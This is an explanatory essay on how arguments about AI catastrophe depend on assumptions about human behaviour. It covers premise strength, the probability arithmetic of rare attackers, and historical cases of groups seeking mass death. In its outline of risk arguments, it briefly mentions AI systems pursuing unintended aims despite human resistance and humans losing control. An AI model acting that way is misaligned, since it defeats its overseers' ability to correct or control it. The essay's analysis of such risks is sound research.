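# AI risk arguments that rest on weak assumptions about human choices

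## What arguments about AI risk assume about people

Arguments about AI risk are arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a dictatorship that nobody can remove or human extinction. Each of these arguments has a premise, sometimes unstated, about what people, firms or states will do, want or believe. Such a premise is called a behavioural assumption here. The arguments need one because an AI system that could help to make a weapon causes deaths only if somebody uses the weapon, and a system that nobody can control is dangerous only if somebody builds it and switches it on. Much of the debate, however, is about how capable AI systems will become and whether their makers can control them.

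Some arguments assume far more about people's behaviour than others. One may require only that one person in a million misuse a capability, while another requires that most firms race each other or that a particular leader want domination. The first assumption is weak in the logical sense, meaning that it rules out little and so is true in many possible situations. A weak assumption can have excellent evidence behind it, and it usually takes less evidence to establish than a strong one.

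### Premises, validity and soundness

A premise is a statement offered in support of a conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. For example, it is valid but unsound to argue that all toasters are time machines because all toasters are golden and all golden things are time machines. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A critic who shows that an argument about AI relies on a false premise about people has therefore removed one reason to expect a catastrophe, but has not shown that none will come.

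Few people who worry about AI claim to have a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* distinguishes deductive validity, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive validity, where they only make it very likely. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concedes that people who expect ruin from AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do) have made "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", not a crisp deduction. Writing their case out as premises and a conclusion is still useful because it exposes the steps that people skip when they speak.

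Arguments about AI risk often leave premises unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning about AI's risks and effects from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and to infer the unstated premises. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual premises but left out about a third of their causal ones. Two human reviewers read 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservation about 196 of them. The paper sorts premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. An assumption about how people behave can fall under several of these categories, so the figures do not show how many of the unstated premises were about people.

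*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contains a clear example of an argument that rests on a weak assumption about human choices. The entry on "catastrophic tools" argues that AI poses an existential risk because it will speed up the development of other technologies that would threaten humanity if developed, and will widen access to them. The premises don't include the claim that anyone will use these technologies. The first counterargument listed is that developing a potentially catastrophic technology does not clearly make its use likely.

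### Weaker and stronger premises

The philosopher Richard Heck (2011) gives the usual definition: a claim P is logically stronger than a claim Q if P implies Q but Q does not imply P. UT Austin's teaching notes *Weak and Strong Assertions* give the example that "it is a cow" is stronger than "it is an animal", since every cow is an animal but most animals are not cows. Adding a clause with "and" strengthens a claim, and adding one with "or" weakens it. A weaker claim is never less probable than a stronger claim that implies it, because it is true whenever the stronger one is.

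This definition does not rank two claims when neither implies the other, as with "most AI firms will cut corners" and "one particular general wants to rule the country". People may reasonably call one of these more demanding, but that judgement rests on their view of the world rather than on logic.

### The ladder of behavioural assumptions

A toy argument shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Suppose that a million people have access to an AI model that can guide any of them through making and releasing a contagious pathogen, and that one release is enough to cause a catastrophe. To conclude that a catastrophe will happen, the argument still needs a premise about what those people will do. The table lists five possible premises and shows whether each one supports the conclusion, both in this case and if a catastrophe takes 1,000 separate releases because hospitals and public health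 agencies can contain any smaller number.

| Rung | Behavioural assumption | Does the conclusion follow if one release is enough? | Does it follow if it takes 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All of the million will release a pathogen | Yes | Yes |
| Most | More than half of them will | Yes | Yes |
| A set share | At least one in 10,000 will | Yes | No: the assumption guarantees only 100 releases |
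| At least one | At least one of them will | Yes | No |
| A named person | Smith, who is one of them, will | Yes | No |

If one release is enough, all five versions are valid, and the strong assumptions at the top are unnecessary. Nobody believes that a million people would all start a plague, so the "everyone" version is unsound, like the argument about toasters. The "at least one" version reaches the same conclusion from a premise that many people would accept. Anyone who denies that premise must defend the very strong claim that not one person in the million will ever do it.

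Each assumption, from "everyone" down to "at least one", follows from the one above it, provided that somebody is able to do the thing in question. UT Austin's *Weaker Statements/Stronger Statements* warns that "at least one" is not straightforwardly weaker than "all". If nobody can build a weapon, "everyone who can build this weapon will use it" is vacuously true, but "at least one person who can build it will use it" is false. Claiming that at least one person will do something therefore also means claiming that somebody can. The toy argument assumes a million able people, but anyone making a real argument has to show that such people exist.

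"A set share" can also mean two things. It can be a headcount, so that one in 10,000 of a million people is 100 people. It can also be each person's chance of acting, in which case the number who act depends partly on luck and may be zero. The chance that at least one person acts then grows with N, the number of people able to cause the harm, and with p, each person's chance of acting in a given year.

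The assumption that a particular named person will act is a strong one, although it looks the most modest because it concerns only one person. "Smith will do it" implies that at least one person will, but "at least one person will do it" does not imply that Smith will. Even "most people will do it" does not imply it, because Smith may be in the minority. The assumption is also fragile because it depends on one person. Smith's arrest or change of heart would make it false, while "at least one of them will" could still be true if any one person dropped out.

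In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues from the assumption that at least one person will attempt a mass killing. Even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, he writes, "it only has to materialize once". He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as AI makes one widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years. His argument can therefore assume little about each person because it covers so many people over that time.

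### Conduct and motive

"Someone will release it" is a claim about what a person will do. That person could act from malice, greed (an extortionist whose bluff fails) or curiosity, or by mistake. Each possibility makes the premise weaker, because it adds another way for the premise to be true. "Someone will release it out of hatred for humanity" is a much stronger claim, and a critic can attack it with evidence about hatred alone.

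Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that the people AI would help most, disturbed individuals without skill, may not want to use a pathogen. A pathogen may infect its maker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, does not fit the military fantasies of many violent people, and takes months of patient work to make. These reasons all concern the motives and temperament of one type of attacker. Amodei replies by adding ideological terrorists, who have put long effort into past attacks, and people who might be tempted in future by a more selective pathogen. This widens the premise, but how much it adds depends on how many such people there are, which is an empirical question.

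Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to do harm. If an argument is widened to include error and curiosity, it is no longer purely about misuse, and the remedies change. A threat of prison may deter an extortionist but do little about a careless hobbyist. A premise can also become too broad to be useful. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticise on these grounds the claim that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, meaning people's reckless, unwise or malicious behaviour. A defender can call each counterexample another frailty, but the claim then becomes true of any harm from any technology and gives no guidance about AI.

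### Four arguments in outline

**Misuse.** AI gives many people uplift, meaning it makes them more able to do harm than other available help would. If even a few of them use it to attack, and defences fail, very large numbers of people die.

In the race argument, firms or states compete to build powerful AI, and each fears falling behind more than it fears an accident. They drop precautions that all would prefer to keep, until one deploys a system that does catastrophic damage.

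In the **misalignment** scenario, AI systems pursue aims that their makers or users did not intend, and become capable enough to do so despite human resistance. Humanity loses control of its future, although no one wanted that outcome.

**Power seizure.** A small group uses AI to replace the many soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The group can then take or keep power against the will of nearly everyone else.

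These arguments usually rest on assumptions of different strength. The misuse argument, as Amodei's version shows, needs at least one person who would choose to do harm. Race arguments tend to need a claim about most of the actors involved, or at least about what the leading competitors want and fear. Amodei, for instance, worries about a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting although all would do better if none did. His example is the filters that block help with biological weapons. They account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and any company could save money by removing them. He also ranks the actors who might seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI next. It is a strong assumption that any particular actor on the list would do so, and a weaker one that at least one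 of them would.

The misalignment argument makes assumptions about people that are easy to miss. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives its basic form in three steps: superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, those goals would probably be very bad by human standards, and the future would then probably be very bad. Her first step begins "if superhuman AI systems are built", a condition that depends on people choosing to build them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* also lists an assumption called "Inaction", that nobody takes further special action against the risk. This is a strong claim about everyone with the power to act.

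### What weak premises buy, and what they cost

Someone who thinks people are mostly decent and someone who thinks they are mostly selfish can both accept that one person in a million would do something terrible. Weak behavioural assumptions like this one are appealing because they let people who disagree about human nature argue from common ground. Critical Thinker Academy's *When is "Strong" Both Good and Bad?* recommends looking for the weakest premises that still entail the conclusion, since strong ones assume more than most audiences will grant.

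A weaker assumption about people requires a stronger premise elsewhere. In the toy argument, "most of them will do it" leads to a catastrophe even if that takes a thousand releases, but "at least one of them will" does so only if a single release is enough, which is a strong claim about pathogens and public health. The number of people able to do it also matters. If there are only fifty trained virologists instead of a million people, a rate of one in 10,000 gives little reason to expect any release.

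An optimist can therefore accept the weak assumption and reject the conclusion. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the podcast guests whose reasoning Koçak and colleagues mapped, holds that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that people's own AI assistants will screen out AI-driven attempts to manipulate them. He can grant that somebody will try to cause a disaster, because his optimism depends on what happens after the attempt. In the podcast debates over existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others) were about causal claims and forecasts, and 11% were about values.

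Weakening all of an argument's premises eventually weakens its conclusion too. In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, Lovre complains that arguments for extinction by AI often assume "way, way too much" without saying so, and offers a replacement with two premises. The first is that AI is likely to change every aspect of life on Earth, faster and more deeply than anything since our species began. The second is that fast, dramatic change is difficult to steer precisely, particularly when the technology is very new and many powerful parties have interests that may not align. Lovre concludes that it is possible the change will go badly for human flourishing.

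This argument assumes about as little about people as an argument can. It doesn't require anyone to be malicious or to race. It depends almost entirely on its premise about technology, which is a very strong one. Even so, its conclusion is only that a bad outcome is possible, and Lovre says openly that the argument implies nothing about how likely that outcome is. AI Impacts raises this difficulty against a similar argument, which is based on the size of AI's effects. The world's electricity supply also has large effects, but nobody regards electricity producers as an existential risk for that reason.

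In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner grants all such arguments together one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds of doom. Zoellner says this raises the probability from 13% to 30%, but doubling the odds would raise it only to about 23%. By "weak", Zoellner means that the arguments prove little, not that their premises are weak.

A possibility can still justify action if the argument adds a premise about what people ought to do. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) makes what he calls an ultra-minimal argument of this kind in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. He assumes that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within five years, that social and political barriers will not by default prevent it, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it. He adds the principle that people should not neglect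 credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, and concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precaution. One commenter, writing as fergusq, replied that companies and governments already take the risk seriously, so it is not neglected, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist. The commenter was disputing the principle Chappell added, rather than his assumptions about human behaviour.

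## The arithmetic of "at least one person will do it"

It can be almost certain that somebody will cause a catastrophe even if each person is extremely unlikely to. A short formula gives the chance that at least one person will do so in a year from N, the number of people able to cause the harm, and p, each person's yearly chance of causing it, but the formula holds only under certain conditions. Some kinds of uncertainty about p can reduce the chance from 63% to 10%, even when N and the average p stay the same.

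### The formula

Suppose that each of N people has the same chance p of causing the harm this year. Suppose also that their choices are independent, meaning that one person's choice gives no information about another's once their rates are known. Each person then has a chance of 1 − p of not causing the harm. Independence allows these chances to be multiplied, so the chance that nobody causes it is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person does is whatever remains:

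1 − (1 − p)^N

If two people each have a one-half chance of acting, independently of each other, the chance that neither acts is a quarter, so the chance that at least one does is three quarters.

There is a simpler version for small p. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then very close to −p, which makes (1 − p)^N very close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one act is therefore about

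1 − e^(−Np)

Only the product Np matters here. A million people with a one-in-a-million chance each are as dangerous as a thousand people with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. Np is also the expected number of harmful acts per year. When it is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one act in a year, so an Np of 0.01 gives a 1% chance and 0.1 gives 9.5%. An Np of 1 gives 63% rather than 100%, because some years would have several acts and others none. An Np of 3 gives 95%.

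### How long a civilization lasts

If N and p stay the same, the chance of getting through y years without the harm is (1 − p)^(Ny). In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, uses this formula to model how long a civilization survives once some of its members can destroy it. His *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same model to argue that a superintelligence would add little to the danger that people already pose.

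The model's main output is the median survival time, the time by which the civilization has a 50% chance of having collapsed. Setting (1 − p)^(Ny) equal to one half and solving for y gives y = ln 0.5 / (N ln(1 − p)), or about 0.7/(Np) when p is small. Sotos's figures for p equal to one in a million per year are as follows.

| People able to end civilization | What the number represents | Median survival |
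|---|---|---|
| 2,755 | People and families with at least $1 billion, in case an attack needs that much money | 251 years |
| 3,000 | A round number of molecular biologists who know how to do it | 231 years |
| 30,000 | Ten times as many | 23 years |
| About 180,000 | Authors of five or more papers on genetic techniques, 2008 to 2015 | 3.8 years |

If 3,000 people are able to cause a collapse, the median time until one happens is 231 years, but there is still a 3% chance of collapse in the first decade and a 26% chance in the first century.

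Every row represents the same total risk. If each able person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year, the chance that someone has done it reaches 50% after about 693,000 person-years of ability, whether 3,000 people have the ability for 231 years or 180,000 have it for less than four. If the number of able people starts at 3,000 and doubles every two years, the median time falls from 231 years to about 13, even though nobody has become more malicious.

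The figure of 3.8 years depends on a very strong assumption about technology. Sotos assumes that anyone with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques could create, or at least copy, a microbe that would bring down civilization, and he uses publication counts to estimate how many people have that knowledge. He admits this part of his essay is speculative. If 180,000 people had had this ability and this p since 2015, civilization would have had about a 14% chance of surviving until the end of 2026. Its survival is some evidence that N or p is lower, though not strong evidence, since nobody would be around to do the calculation if civilization had collapsed.

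His p is the yearly chance that a person ends civilization, so it combines the chances that the person tries, that the weapon works and that defences fail. A p of one in a million could describe a population in which one person in a million tries each year and always succeeds, or one in which one person in a thousand tries and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Anyone who wants to assume little about people has to separate these factors, because only the first is about human choices.

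### Cooper's model and the silent sky

Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already used a similar idea to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations. Cooper argues that every civilization that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry. It will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everybody.

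Both models need only one individual to act, but Cooper's attacker kills the entire species, while Sotos's need only cause a collapse, which he defines as a loss of technology so deep that, for example, communication between stars becomes impossible. Cooper also concludes that every civilization destroys itself. The formula supports this in the very long run, because the chance of survival falls towards zero if Np stays above some fixed positive number. But it does not show that the end comes soon. An Np of one in a million a year would give a median survival time of nearly 700,000 years, long enough for a civilization to find a defence or settle other planets. Sotos's model makes the timing depend on explicit values of N and p, so a critic can see which value to dispute.

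*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* also uses its model to explain why we haven't detected other civilizations. It calculates that after 80 times the median survival time, the number of civilizations has halved 80 times, leaving only one in 10^24. This result depends on the assumption that civilizations have similar rates of self-destruction. If 1% of them have an Np of zero, perhaps because their biology is hard to attack, then at least 1% survive no matter how much time passes. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, points out that self-destruction has to be extremely reliable to explain the lack of detections, and that destroying 99% of civilizations would do little to explain it.

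### One person in a million, or one chance in a million a year

"One person in a million would do it" has two easily confused meanings. It can describe a rate, as in Sotos's model, where every able person has a one-in-a-million chance of acting each year. It can also describe a share of people, where one person in a million is willing and the other 999,999 would never do it.

Suppose a million people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. The chance that nobody does is 37% in the first year but only 0.7% over five years, because each year gives everyone another opportunity. Now suppose instead that each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being the type who is willing to do it. The chance that nobody is willing is again 37%, but it stays at 37% after five years or fifty, unless new people gain the ability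 or somebody's character changes.

The difference is larger when few people have the ability. In Sotos's example with 3,000 able people, the risk reaches 50% after 231 years. If "one in a million" is instead the share of people who are willing, and careers last 30 years, fewer than 30,000 people will have had the ability over those 231 years. The chance that at least one of them was willing is between 2% and 3%.

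A person who will act once at some point in a 30-year career has an average rate of one in 30 a year. If one able person in a million is like this, the average p is one in 30 million. Using the share of people willing to commit mass murder, one in a million, as p would overstate the yearly risk thirtyfold. A yearly average can also understate the early risk when a technology spreads suddenly. If an AI model gave a million people a new ability overnight, any who had long been willing might act within months, and the danger would come early instead of building up at a steady rate. The total risk grows over several years, as Amodei worries it will, only if able people act at some rate each year or new people steadily gain the ability.

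### When people differ

The formula still works well when some able people are more dangerous than others. In an appendix, Sotos shows that as long as nobody's p is above about 0.1, the model gives nearly the same answer if Np is replaced by the sum of everybody's individual rates, so a person with twice the normal p counts as two people.

Suppose that N is one million and the average p is one in a million. If everyone has the average p, the chance of at least one act in a year is 63%. If ten people each have a p of 0.1 and the other 999,990 have a p of zero, the average is the same and the chance is 65%. The argument therefore needs only the sum of everyone's p, with no assumption about what ordinary people are like or whether everyone has some capacity for evil.

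According to a remark in Sotos's original model, spreading p around its mean always shortens survival. For differences between people, this follows from a standard inequality: the product of several positive numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Here, the numbers are each person's chance of not causing the harm. If two people each have a p of 0.5, the chance that neither acts is 25% (0.5 × 0.5). If one has a p of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the chance is 9% (0.1 × 0.9).

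A single very dangerous person can matter more than thousands of others. Sotos calculates that if one of the 2,755 billionaires he considers had a 15% chance a year of ending civilization, the median survival time would fall from 251 years to 4.2. An argument based on the shorter figure would be fragile, because the median would return to about 250 years if that one person died.

Real estimates have to account for groups that make attempts at different rates. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. He divides people into those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. His central estimates of the chance that a person in each group tries to make a virus in a given year are 0.3,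 0.03 and 0.01 in a million, respectively. He gives the biologists the highest rate partly because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, which could make trying more attractive.

The p in the formula should therefore be the average among people who have the ability, not among the whole population. When technology gives more people the ability, it also changes the makeup of that group. Righetti considers a future AI system that helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus such as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, even though he doubles the rates for the two less expert groups. Nearly all the newly able people come from those groups, and their rates are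 still lower than the biologists'.

If AI gave the ability mainly to disturbed people who lack skill, as Amodei fears, the risk could instead rise faster than N, the number of able people. That depends on how ability and willingness are correlated, which can't be determined from N alone.

Righetti's baseline also shows how much the result depends on p. His 89,000 able people are about half as many as Sotos's 180,000. Yet his yearly risk of 0.15% implies a median wait of about 460 years for an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, a far smaller disaster than the collapse of civilization. These estimates imply a p of roughly one in 60 million a year for each able person. Part of the gap comes from differences in how success is defined in each model, since Righetti gives a released virus only about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic.

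When actors differ in capability, most of the total risk can also come from either a few capable actors or many weak ones. *Who Should We Fear More*, by Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, models actors with very unequal power who attempt a chain of independent steps. In this model, a biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But when fewer steps are needed, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. An AI system that removes steps could therefore turn an argument about a few governments into one about a very large number of individuals.

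### When nobody knows the rate

Uncertainty about a rate that everybody shares has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each of a million people has a p of one in 100,000 and a 90% chance that they all have a p of zero, perhaps depending on some unknown fact about human psychology. A tenth of one in 100,000 is one in a million, so the average p is still one in a million. At the higher rate, Np is 10 and at least one act is almost certain, while at a rate of zero nobody acts. The overall chance of at least one act is therefore about 10%, not 63%.

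The table compares these cases over one year and over ten. It also includes a case in which everyone is dangerous in some years and nobody is in others.

| How p varies among a million people (average: one in a million a year) | At least one act in a year | At least one act in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the average p | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten people have a p of 0.1, the rest zero | 65% | Over 99.9% |
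| Each year has a separate 10% chance of being one in which everyone's p is 1 in 100,000, and otherwise p is zero | 10% | 65% |
| Everyone's p is permanently 1 in 100,000 (10% chance) or permanently zero (90% chance) | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, a longer period does not raise the risk, because the catastrophe comes almost immediately if people are dangerous and never comes if they are not. Using the average rate in Sotos's formula would give a median survival time of about eight months, even though there is a 90% chance that these people never cause the harm.

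Sotos's rule that spreading p always shortens survival holds when p differs between people, but not when everyone shares the same uncertain p. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both have a p of 0.9 or both have a p of 0.1. The chance that neither acts is 1% in the first case and 81% in the second, which averages to 41%. If each had a known p of 0.5, the chance would be only 25%. The chance that none of N people acts, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, meaning its curve bends upwards, so its average is never less than its value at the average p. Uncertainty about a shared p therefore never lowers the chance of survival and usually raises it.

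This is because the people's choices are no longer independent to someone who does not know the rate. If one person turns out to be dangerous, this suggests that the rate is high and that others are dangerous too. The expected number of acts is still one a year, but most possible worlds have none, and the acts are concentrated in the worlds that have many.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* applies this reasoning to aliens. Multiplying best guesses for the factors that determine the number of civilizations can give a large average, but the paper finds that, once scientific uncertainty is properly included, it is not at all unlikely that humanity is alone. This weakens the silent sky as evidence for Cooper's view, because self-destruction may not be needed to explain the silence. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains the result with a coin toss in which heads means many alien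 civilizations and tails means none. The average is large, but seeing no aliens should not be surprising, because the coin may have landed tails.

The remedy is to calculate the chance of at least one act for each plausible rate and then average those chances. Righetti's range for biologists shows that the order matters even when zero is not a plausible rate. He puts their yearly rate of trying at 0.3 in a million, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 3, and estimates that about 22,000 of them could make a virus and carry out an attack. If both numbers stayed fixed for 30 years, the chance that at least one of these people tried would be 2% at the bottom of the range, 18% at the central estimate and 86% at the top. Giving the three rates equal weight, purely for illustration, produces an average chance of 35%. Averaging the rates first and then calculating the chance gives 52%.

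### Copycats and bad years

Independence can also fail because people influence each other. Righetti describes terrorism as coming in waves, with jihadist attacks in the West rising from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Some studies suggest that media reports of suicides and public shootings lead to imitation. Righetti also notes that COVID-19, which was expected to set off a wave of interest in biological weapons, does not seem to have made them more prominent for ISIS or al-Qaeda.

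Imitation of a successful attack cannot change the chance that a first one occurs, but it does change what a record of past attacks implies. Suppose that attacks of some kind average one a year but come in clusters of five, in which one attacker inspires four others. New clusters then begin once every five years on average, and the chance that at least one begins in a given year is 18%, instead of the 63% that the raw count suggests. Counting all five attacks as separate decisions therefore overstates how likely people are to start an attack without being inspired by an earlier one.

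In the long run, waves of dangerous mood that affect everyone protect a civilization less than permanent uncertainty about the rate does. As the third row of the table shows, a 10% chance of a dangerous mood each year gives a 65% chance of at least one in a decade. If mass violence depends on passing fashions, as a critic might say, that is a reason to expect longer quiet periods, but not permanent ones.

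### A lower bound on the rate

However people's choices are linked, the chance of at least one act in a year is at most N times the average p, but it can be far lower. If N is one million and the average p is one in a million, the chance could be 63%, 10% or almost nothing, depending on how the uncertainty is distributed.

To conclude that somebody will probably act, the argument needs a lower bound on the rate and enough confidence in that bound. Call the bound r and the confidence c. If people's choices are independent given the rate, the chance of at least one act in a year is at least

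c × (1 − (1 − r)^N)

If a million people are able to carry out an attack, 90% confidence that the rate is at least three in a million gives a chance of at least about 86% that an attack occurs. With 50% confidence in the same bound, the minimum is about 48%. Adding more able people raises this minimum toward the level of confidence in the bound, but never above it. Even with a billion able people, someone who gives a 90% probability to a shared rate of zero should put the chance of an attack at no more than 10%.

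Applying the bound to the sum of the rates instead requires a weaker assumption about people. We then only need to be confident that the able population contains some dangerous people, without knowing who they are or whether everyone else is harmless. For example, ten people with a p of 0.1 each would be enough.

A sceptic only needs to argue that the rate might be very low, not that nobody will ever act. If it were one in a billion per person per year, a million people would produce an attack about once in a thousand years. A defender therefore has to give evidence against such low rates, beyond pointing out that a million is a large number.

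The confidence the defender needs depends on the conclusion. A 10% chance that people are dangerous is not enough to show that a catastrophe is likely, but it may be plenty to justify precautions, and an argument like Chappell's starts from a possibility of just 1%.

The absence of past attacks cannot establish a lower bound on p, because it is evidence only against high rates. It is weak evidence even against those if few people had the ability to attack. Suppose that 3,000 people were able to cause a catastrophe throughout the past 30 years and none did. The chance of that was 91% if p was one in a million per person per year, and still 41% if p was one in 100,000. If a million people had had that ability, the higher rate would have made even one year without a catastrophe almost impossible. Evidence for a lower bound therefore has to come from what people have done or tried to do, including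 attacks with weapons that were easier to get.

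## Evidence on how many people would cause mass harm

"One in a million" is a guess. Sotos chose round values for p, the yearly chance that a person able to cause the harm does so, rather than measuring it, and calculated what would follow. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* uses one in 10 million in one example and one in a billion in another, and suggests that human nature may make a rate as low as one in a billion unattainable. According to the same paper, Cooper assigned each of 10 billion people a one-in-10-million chance a year of releasing a deadly agent. Righetti's central estimates for attempts to make a virus range from 0.01 to 0.3 in a million. None of these figures is a safe lower bound, because nobody has shown that the true rate is at least that high.

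Calculating a rate from real cases requires three numbers: how many people caused or tried to cause mass harm, how many could have, and over how many years. For most of the evidence, only the first is known.

### Killing many people and ending civilization

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Most murderers and terrorists do not belong to this group. The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to publish as Phil Torres, argues in *Agential Risks* (2016) that a person who wants human extinction must be willing to die and must also want everyone else dead. Few states or political movements meet both conditions, because they want to rule or change the world and need it to exist. For example, the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity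 (Torres 2016, *Who would destroy the world?*). Someone who only wants civilization to collapse does not have to meet either condition.

Torres divides the agents who might deliberately cause such a catastrophe into five types. One is a superintelligent AI, and the other four are human:

- idiosyncratic actors, who have a private grievance, as many school shooters do
- ecoterrorists, who want to save other species from humanity
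- religious terrorists, above all those who think the world must be destroyed to be saved
- rogue states, which might impose a permanent tyranny but do not want to die out

Torres suspects that the idiosyncratic actors may be the most numerous. In *Existential Terrorism*, terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) add strong negative utilitarians, who believe that only reducing suffering matters and could conclude that ending human life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group or individual that has explicitly adopted this view as its platform.

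These types describe motives, but Torres (2023) also lists four aims in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Motive and aim are largely independent, so counting violent environmentalists, for example, would not show how many of them want humans to go extinct.

People also differ in how willing they are to cause mass harm. One person might give money anonymously to a project meant to cause a catastrophe but risk nothing else, while another would accept torture and death. Some would act only if their act were certain to decide the outcome, while others would act to raise the odds of catastrophe by a fraction of a percentage point. Someone who insists on certainty is unlikely to use an untested pathogen, and someone who will risk only money may give up when threatened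 with prison.

The misuse argument does not always depend on the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want everyone dead. If a pathogen would kill millions of people whatever its user intended, the argument requires only someone who would release it, and that includes people who want to kill a crowd. An argument about deliberate extinction does depend on the apocalyptic residual, which is a much smaller group.

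### People and groups who tried

The table lists well-known cases, most of them from Torres and from Kallenborn and Ackerman.

| Who | Aim | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, a radical environmental group, 1972 | Kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few chosen revolutionaries | None |
| Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", 1978 to 1995 | Bring down industrial civilization | 3 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, 1995 | Start an apocalyptic war that its followers would survive | 13, in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway |
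| Heaven's Gate, a UFO cult, 1997 | Leave the Earth by collective suicide | 39, all members |
| Two students at Columbine High School, 1999 | Carry out an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing | 13 victims |
| Bruce Ivins, according to the FBI, 2001 | Revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme | 5, from anthrax sent by post |

Only RISE and Aum Shinrikyo planned to cause death on a global scale and also tried to get suitable weapons. Aum sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for making earthquakes. Both groups expected some people to survive. Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members.

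Several of the other cases are weaker evidence than they are often taken to be. Kaczynski did not expect his bombs to end civilization. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that would end it, and that the Columbine attackers would have pressed one that killed everyone. Those are guesses about what people would have done with a weapon they never had. The Columbine attackers' plan shows they were willing to kill hundreds, since all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the propane bombs had gone off. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if pressing a button meant millions of people would die, but he risked very little by saying so.

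Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, is unusual because he had the relevant skill. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an expert did kill with a biological weapon, but the motive it proposed was protecting his own work, not causing mass death. The Rajneeshee cult also had a limited aim when it put salmonella in the salad bars of ten Oregon restaurants in 1984. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes that attack as an effort to incapacitate people.

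These cases show that at least a few people have wanted most of humanity dead and have acted on it. The rate they suggest is tiny, even if we generously assume that 100 people knowingly took part in such plots between 1970 and 2020. The world's population averaged about 6 billion over those 50 years, or 300 billion person-years, so the rate would be one in 3 billion a year, which is 3,000 times lower than one in a million. But almost no one alive then had a weapon that could have killed most of humanity, and a person who has the wish without the means usually leaves no trace. The rate among people with the means could therefore be far higher.

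### Shooters and pilots

Guns are easy to get in the United States, so fewer people willing to kill a crowd are stopped by a lack of weapons than in countries where guns are harder to get. The Violence Project, a US research centre, lists about 170 people who shot dead at least four others in public between 1966 and 2019. The population averaged about 260 million over that period, so roughly one resident in 80 million did this per year. Counting only adults with a gun at home might raise the rate three- or fourfold, which would still be well below one in a million. The count also includes attacks that killed only four people, far fewer than a catastrophe would.

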